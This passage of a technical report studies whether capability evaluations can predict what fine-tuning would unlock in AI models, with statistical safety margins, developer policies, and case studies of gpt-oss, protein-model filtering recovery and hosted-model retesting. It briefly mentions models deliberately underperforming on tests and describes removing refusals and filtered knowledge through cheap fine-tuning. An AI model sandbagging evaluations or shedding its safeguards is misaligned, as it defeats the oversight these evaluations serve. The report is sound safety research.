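If fine-tuned scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, these margins are about 30, 21 and 12 points. A battery with a validity of 0.5 is nearly useless for clearing models when the threshold is close to the average, but it can clear half of them when the threshold is high.

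The 1% applies to a model exactly at the cut-off. Models further below it are safer, so the average miss rate among cleared models is lower. With a validity of 0.8 and a threshold of 2, that average is about 0.1%.

These figures are based on an estimated validity coefficient, as if it were the true value. An estimate of 0.8 from 61 independent models is compatible with a true value of 0.69. If that were the true value and T were 2, a model at the cut-off would have a 2% chance of passing the threshold instead of 1%. The margin also applies only to the kind of fine-tuned score used to estimate r. If that score came from a typical run, someone who keeps the best of many runs would get a model past the threshold more often.

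### Uneven scatter and heavy tails

A single spread for all models can be badly wrong. Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, constructed two sets of scores for 1,000 imaginary people, both with a validity of 0.65. In the first set, high scorers on the test all perform well, but low scorers perform anywhere from badly to very well. In the second, low scorers all perform badly and high scorers vary widely. A single cut-off gives the same proportion of correct decisions in both sets, but nearly all the errors in the first are rejected people who would have succeeded, while nearly all the errors in the second are accepted people who fail.

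The first pattern is the dangerous one for an evaluator who clears low-scoring models, and it is also the more plausible. Allred suggests that it can arise when an aptitude test partly measures experience, because some people who score badly gain that experience on the job. Fine-tuning can likewise give a model experience it lacked when it was tested.

Suppose the battery's validity is 0.8, but the spread is 0.8 among the lower-scoring half of models and 0.28 among the upper half. The average variance is still 0.36, so the correlation does not change. But for a low-scoring model, the ordinary margin of 1.4 now leaves a 4% chance of a miss, and lowering that to 1% requires a margin of 1.86. The spread also differs between tasks, and Luo, Wang and Tang warn that a task's predictability may change with the training settings or the model family. An evaluator should therefore not reuse a margin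 from a task that is easier to predict.

Heavy tails, meaning more extreme results than a bell curve would give, matter most when the evaluator wants a very low miss rate. A common model of such tails is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. If it replaces a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and the validity is 0.8, the margin for a 1% miss rate grows only from 1.4 to 1.6, but the margin for a 0.1% miss rate grows from 1.9 to 3.5.

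Sometimes the results form two separate clusters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random numbers and trained it further on news mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They repeated this from 80 random starts for each proportion of questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some runs scored near zero because the model had not learned the answer format, while others reached chance level (25%) or better. Above 20%, every run scored around chance or better. The clusters also appeared in the loss, so they did not come only from scoring answers as right or wrong.

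Ordinary fine-tuning keeps all of a model's weights, so its results may vary less. But assuming that they follow a bell curve could still understate the chance of passing a threshold. Suppose 95% of runs end at 20 points and 5% at 80. The average is 23 and the standard deviation is about 13. A bell curve with those values gives a 0.2% chance of passing a threshold of 60, but the true chance is 5%. Someone who tried ten runs would have a 40% chance of at least one success.

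### How many models it takes to check the rule

To check a clearance rule directly, researchers have to fine-tune models that it would clear and count the misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, so if researchers see no misses, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than that. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995) recommended this bound to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and credited the formula to Hanley. They limited it to samples of more than 30 because it is too rough for smaller ones.

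Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 cleared models with no misses, or about 470 with one miss. The 61 models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned would give a bound of about 5% if they were independent and the rule had cleared them all. But they come from six families, and if each family counted only once, the exact bound would be 39%.

Most collections are somewhere in between. A rough correction for related models is

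effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

where m is the number of models per family and c is the correlation between misses within a family. With 300 models in families of ten and a c of 0.3, the effective number is only 81, and the bound rises from 1% to 3.7%. Researchers would need about 1,100 such models to get back to 1%. They also cannot rely on developers' names to find the families. *Independence Tests for Language Models* reports that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

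Far fewer data exist for dangerous capabilities. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) examines what open models could do without their safeguards, but its case study covers two model families and uses harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Even a perfect record on two independent families would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%.

The sizes of forecast errors can provide more information than counts of misses. With 61 independent models, researchers can estimate the spread of the errors to within about 18%, but they have to assume the shape of the distribution's tail to set a margin from it. They can avoid that assumption by using the largest past error as the margin. If 99 earlier models and a new one are drawn from the same population, the new model's error has a 1% chance of exceeding the largest of the 99. This chance is an average across models, and it doesn't hold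 if the new model is unlike the old ones.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a related method and a sound way of testing it. The researchers forecast when a small model trained on an artificial language would acquire a skill, and used 15 training runs to set the width of the forecast intervals. They then fixed the whole rule and tested it on new runs with a different model or language. All 20 alarms came before the skill appeared, and 19 of the 20 intervals contained the moment when it appeared. But 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

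### What each mistake costs

The right miss rate depends on the costs. Let F be the cost of a false clearance, A the cost of a false alarm and p the chance that a model would pass the threshold. Flagging the model is cheaper on average when

p > A / (A + F)

If a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should flag any model with more than a 1% chance of passing. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the limit falls to about 0.1%, and at that level the margin depends heavily on the shape of the tail.

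Developers can also discover a false clearance after they have released the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that a technique discovered later may reveal that a model was released without sufficient safeguards.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the evaluator does next. Withholding a harmless model could cost a developer a great deal, but fine-tuning it to check whether it is dangerous costs much less. This is the main reason to use a battery to decide which models to fine-tune, rather than which are dangerous.

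### A two-stage rule

Evaluators could combine the battery with fine-tuning as follows:

1. Fix the threshold, the acceptable chance of a miss and the fine-tuning procedure before seeing any scores. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly advises agreeing on thresholds while designing an evaluation, so that nobody argues about them during it.
2. Give the model the battery and calculate its expected fine-tuned score.
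3. Clear the model if that score is below the threshold by at least the margin.
4. Fine-tune every other model and judge it by the result.
5. Fine-tune a random sample of the cleared models as well, to look for misses.

If a model is unlike those used to calculate the margin, as filtered and unlearned models are, evaluators should fine-tune it directly instead of relying on the battery, because the battery's errors may be much larger for that model.

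Suppose 1,000 models go through this process, the threshold is two standard deviations above average, and the chance of a miss at the cut-off is 1%. About 23 of them would pass the threshold after fine-tuning.

| Validity | Cleared by the battery | Misses among them | Sent to fine-tuning | Dangerous models among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 488 | 1.9 | 512 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 775 | 0.9 | 225 | 22 |
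| 0.94 | 900 | 0.2 | 100 | 23 |

At a validity of 0.8, the battery avoids more than three-quarters of the fine-tuning and misses about one dangerous model. About nine in ten of the models sent to fine-tuning are false alarms, which is acceptable if each leads only to an unnecessary training run.

Fine-tuning can miss dangerous models too. If the evaluators' own runs miss 10% of the dangerous models sent to them, that adds about two misses, more than the battery causes, so better fine-tuning would prevent more misses than a better battery. The Google DeepMind paper leaves open how much fine-tuning effort is enough, because further improvement is always possible. A second margin can cover part of the shortfall. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, suggests setting thresholds conservatively in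 case testers have not brought out everything a model can do.

Without the random sample, evaluators would never learn about misses among the cleared models. Testing 5% of the 775 cleared models gives 39 cases, and finding no misses among them would bound the miss rate at about 7%. Evaluators could tighten the bound by pooling several years of results, provided the battery and the models had not changed too much. To bound the risk of the whole process, they should not simply add the 95% limits for the two stages. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the 3/n rule for pessimism that compounds when people combine several such limits.

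The two-stage rule saves the least work for models near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70 points, the validity is 0.8 and fine-tuned scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The rule then clears only models with an expected score below about 49 on the basis of the battery. A new model with an expected score of 60 has an 87% chance of staying under the threshold, but its developer would still have to fine-tune it.

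## Fine-tuning in tests for dangerous capabilities

If a model is close to a danger threshold, its developer has to fine-tune it to find out which side it would end up on. Some developers already do this before they publish a model's weights. Their results and a recent study of protein models show how far evaluators can trust direct scores on dangerous subjects.

### What developers' policies require

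OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI commits not to release a model at that level without sufficient safeguards.

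The framework calls for fine-tuning only in some cases. Evaluators must approximate what the attackers in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the model, given the access those attackers would have. They use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Evaluators should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to publish its weights. A hosted model, which runs only on its developer's computers, may need a new assessment if OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune it.

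OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model could do, and promises to allow for this uncertainty. It sets an indicative threshold in advance for each automated test. If no score reaches its threshold, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is not dangerous. How many dangerous models this process would miss depends on how far the thresholds are below the real danger level, and OpenAI's testing rules do not give a number for that margin.

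When a model is below OpenAI's High threshold, versions that OpenAI itself fine-tunes from it ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to think their abilities have grown significantly. This is sensible if the original model is far below the threshold, but if it is just below, a modest gain could take a fine-tuned version over. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, and evaluators then have to overcome this or assume a conservatively high score.

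The framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising it after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

The history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, shows how hard it is to keep to a numerical margin. An early version called for a "6x scaling buffer", meaning room for a sixfold increase in scale. In an October 2024 changelog entry, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not give confident ones. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk from these gaps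 was small at the time, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future. The buffer was meant for larger models rather than fine-tuned copies of the same one, but establishing it required a similar forecast from test scores.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. That month, the company wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

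These voluntary policies served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the company's basis for managing the most serious risks.

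### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model to score as high as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

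The researchers first used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing dangerous requests, which did not lower its general abilities. They then trained it on biology with a web browser, and on cybersecurity with a browser and a command line. For comparison, they tested o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights are not public. In biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse.

| Test | gpt-oss after fine-tuning | Compared with o3 |
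|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Above the experts' level of about 20% (the released model scored 0% because it refused) | Lower |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | About level with Kimi K2, another open model | One point higher |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below the experts' level of 54%, despite extra training on this skill | Lower |
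| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slightly higher than before, within the margin of error | Lower |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | 0% without hints | Also 0% without hints |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser. Fine-tuning therefore mainly elicited abilities the model already had and gave it better access to information. The direct score of 0% on the first test reflected the model's refusals, so an evaluator who took it for ignorance would have greatly underestimated what the model knew.

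In cybersecurity, direct scores would have been a good forecast of scores after fine-tuning. The original model never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Wallace and colleagues tried three other ways to raise the scores, including supervised fine-tuning, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones at least once. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would be risky for someone trying to attack a live system unnoticed.

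One likely reason for the small gain is that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent. If so, scores measured before fine-tuning may predict fine-tuned scores better for models with thorough post-training than for base models, because fine-tuning has less capability left to bring out, though one model is not enough to establish this.

### How the results informed the release

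According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either subject. OpenAI found that another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly as well, on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

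The first conclusion depends heavily on the comparison with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold, so a weaker model should be below it too. But this does not show how far below the threshold either model was. On other biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. If o3 was only just under the threshold, the fine-tuned model was not far below it either.

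Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those models and overstated the risk gpt-oss added. Judging a model only by the risk it adds also has a larger problem. If each new open model is slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass and the series can still cross the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

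The study also did not find the highest scores the model could reach. Its scaffolds were simple, and its training datasets were fairly small and left out some skills. The cybersecurity data, for instance, contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining on the removed documents might have raised scores more than reinforcement learning did.

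### Protein models that relearned what a filter had removed

Researchers have since tried restoring the missing data in another kind of model, the protein language model, which learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as an ordinary language model learns from text. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and several have left virus data out of the training set as a safeguard. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), which summarises the new study, says that some developers of open models have cited filtering to justify publishing weights.

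In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers from the Institute and elsewhere pretrained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all available proteins and others on all but the viral ones. They tested how well each model filled in missing amino acids, predicted the effects of mutations, and identified distant parts of a protein that touch when it folds.

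Filtering worked as intended at first. In the largest models, it lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 on 31 viral data sets, but barely changed it on 186 non-viral ones. The damage to viral predictions also grew with model size. From the smallest to the largest models, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral mutations, but 99% as much on non-viral mutations.

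The researchers then fine-tuned filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out of training. They counted an ability as restored when the model matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the computation this took, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations each). The figures for filling in amino acids cover one large group of viral proteins.

| Parameters | Filling in amino acids | Predicting mutation effects |
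|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | less than 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 4.8 to 7.1 |

The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. Pretraining a model of that size on 315 billion tokens takes about 5,700 exaFLOPs, so restoring the ability took less than 0.5% of the compute used in pretraining.

Two models of the same size differed clearly on viral proteins before fine-tuning but were about level afterwards. This is direct evidence that a low score before fine-tuning does not mean a model can't learn much. A forecast based on the filtered model's viral score would have been too low by roughly the initial gap between the two models. Its score on non-viral proteins would have been a better guide, because the two models had matched on those from the start.

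The recovery also held on new viral data sets. After the researchers trained the models further on laboratory measurements, the restored model scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered one on these sets, while the filtered model without restoration scored 0.063 lower. Even training on non-viral measurements alone closed 63% of the filtered model's original gap in predicting viral mutations, but the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap between them remained.

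O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but this may not conflict with the findings above, because even their longest training run was small. The protein study estimates that the run cost about $50, and it took about 13 exaFLOPs, slightly less than the largest protein model needed. A few times as much training would quite possibly have taught the filtered language models the missing biology. The relevant data may also be easier to find for proteins, since most viral sequences are in public databases and already in the right format.

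The protein results come from models of a single design, each trained only once. That design is relatively weak on viral proteins even without filtering. Retroviruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's loss of skill at filling in viral amino acids, so filtering had much less effect on most other viruses. None of the tests measured the ability to cause harm. Recovery also took more resources as model size rose, so the resources needed might become a real obstacle for much larger models.

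### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published the weights of its language models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test that informed the decision: its own evaluations, tests by outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the models could do.

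The company tested whether the models had dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and whether they could use it in realistic settings. It also tested a broader range of harmful requests, including some that used images or sound. The results were similar to those of other open models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users.

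Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. As in the gpt-oss assessment, the company mainly compared its model with models that people could already download. It did not rely only on finding that Inkling was no more capable, and also asked whether the model would make harmful abilities easier to use, since people can customise it and it can work with images and sound. This question usefully supplements a test score, because people may make many more attempts with a model that is cheap and easy to fine-tune.

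The same document argues for releasing models in stages. A developer might start with monitored access to a hosted model, then let users fine-tune it on the developer's computers, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports doing so. During the second stage, the developer could check its forecast against what customers achieve by fine-tuning, while it can still restrict access. The comparison would miss anyone who hides their work or waits for the weights.

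### Retesting hosted models

A developer that hosts its model can correct a mistaken assessment. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded that the model did reach the threshold and needed stronger safeguards (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost, according to Constantin. If OpenAI had published Astra's weights after the first assessment, it could not have imposed that monitoring on people running their own copies.

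Outside testing can also lead a developer to change a hosted model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions, including one without any biological safeguards. One early version, with its separate safety filters switched off, rarely refused to help evade the screening of orders for biological material. Less than two weeks after SecureBio first got access, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of these requests. With an open model, the developer has to make such a fix before release, and users may still be able to remove it by fine-tuning.

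Retesting is necessary partly because hosted models change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular tests with 542 biology prompts. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This was a change in refusals rather than ability, but it shows that a release-day score can become outdated even if no outsider modifies the model.

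Evaluators can retest a hosted model, so a forecast based on a small set of tests only has to hold until the next round of testing and needs a smaller safety margin. For a model with open weights, the forecast has to cover every fine-tuning method that people will invent for as long as the model is worth using. This difference also depends on keeping the hosted model's weights secure, because anyone who stole them could fine-tune the model like an open one.

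### Does validity carry over to dangerous tasks?

Nearly all the validity coefficients in earlier sections come from ordinary benchmarks. Whether they hold for dangerous tasks depends on how much of a model's ability to learn those tasks comes from a general ability to learn.

In Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned scores, a common factor explained 86% of the variance across benchmarks that included medicine. This is the best argument that general tests can predict how well a model would learn dangerous skills. If learning dangerous biology draws on the same factor, the tests should forecast it fairly well.

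The gpt-oss study gives this some support. OpenAI had cut several biology data sets by about half in gpt-oss's pretraining, but not in that of its o4-mini model. The two models had similar scores on general benchmarks. When Wallace and colleagues trained both to stop refusing, their biology scores were similar too, so the general scores had predicted the biology scores well. But this is only one pair of models, and halving some of the data is a mild change. Suppose a model's avoidable loss on a subject is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.1. Halving the data would then increase that loss by only 7%, while removing nearly all of it would increase the loss far more.

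In cybersecurity, most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw had causes unrelated to security. The model misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches. A general test of agent skills would probably detect these weaknesses. However, stronger models make fewer such mistakes, so differences in specialist skill may matter more among them, which could make the general test a worse predictor.

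Predictions may be less reliable when a developer has filtered a subject out of a model's training data. General tests would tend to overestimate how quickly the model could learn the subject, leading to false alarms, while tests on the subject itself would tend to underestimate what it could learn, leading to misses. Evaluators worried mainly about misses should therefore give more weight to general ability when a filtered model scores badly on dangerous biology. A model that has had unusually good training in a dangerous subject may learn more than its general scores suggest, so a high score on the subject should still count as a warning.

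Getting the training data is a bigger difficulty. Zhang and colleagues had public training data for every benchmark, and the protein researchers could restore the missing ability cheaply because the sequences were public. But many practical laboratory skills are not publicly documented. For one test in the gpt-oss study, experts wrote questions about protocols that they had used themselves and that cannot be found online. A model's score on such skills after fine-tuning depends partly on what data the person training it has. An evaluator who trains only on public data may accurately predict what an amateur could achieve but underestimate what a well-funded laboratory could do with its own records. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

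Weaker validity would require a larger safety margin. If general ability explained 86% of the variance in fine-tuned scores on a dangerous task, and those scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, a margin of about 13 points would keep the chance of a miss at 1%. If general ability explained only half the variance, the margin would need to be about 25 points. An evaluator who used the 13-point margin in that case would clear models with an 11% chance of passing the threshold.

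To measure directly how well the tests predict the results of fine-tuning, researchers would have to fine-tune dozens of models on a dangerous task. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned one, and say that they lacked the capacity to do the same for every model they compared it with. If such a study succeeded, it would also create dozens of dangerous models. Even then, the outcome being predicted would be a test score rather than harm. Turner (2026) examines how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*.

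Researchers could partly answer this question by studying a harmless subject with similar features, such as a specialised branch of crop breeding. They would need some models with the subject filtered out of their pretraining data, and breeders' unpublished records to use for fine-tuning. If general tests predicted fine-tuned scores in that subject about as well as they do on public benchmarks, it would be more reasonable to rely on them for dangerous biology. If the predictions were much worse, developers could use the measured error to set their safety margins.
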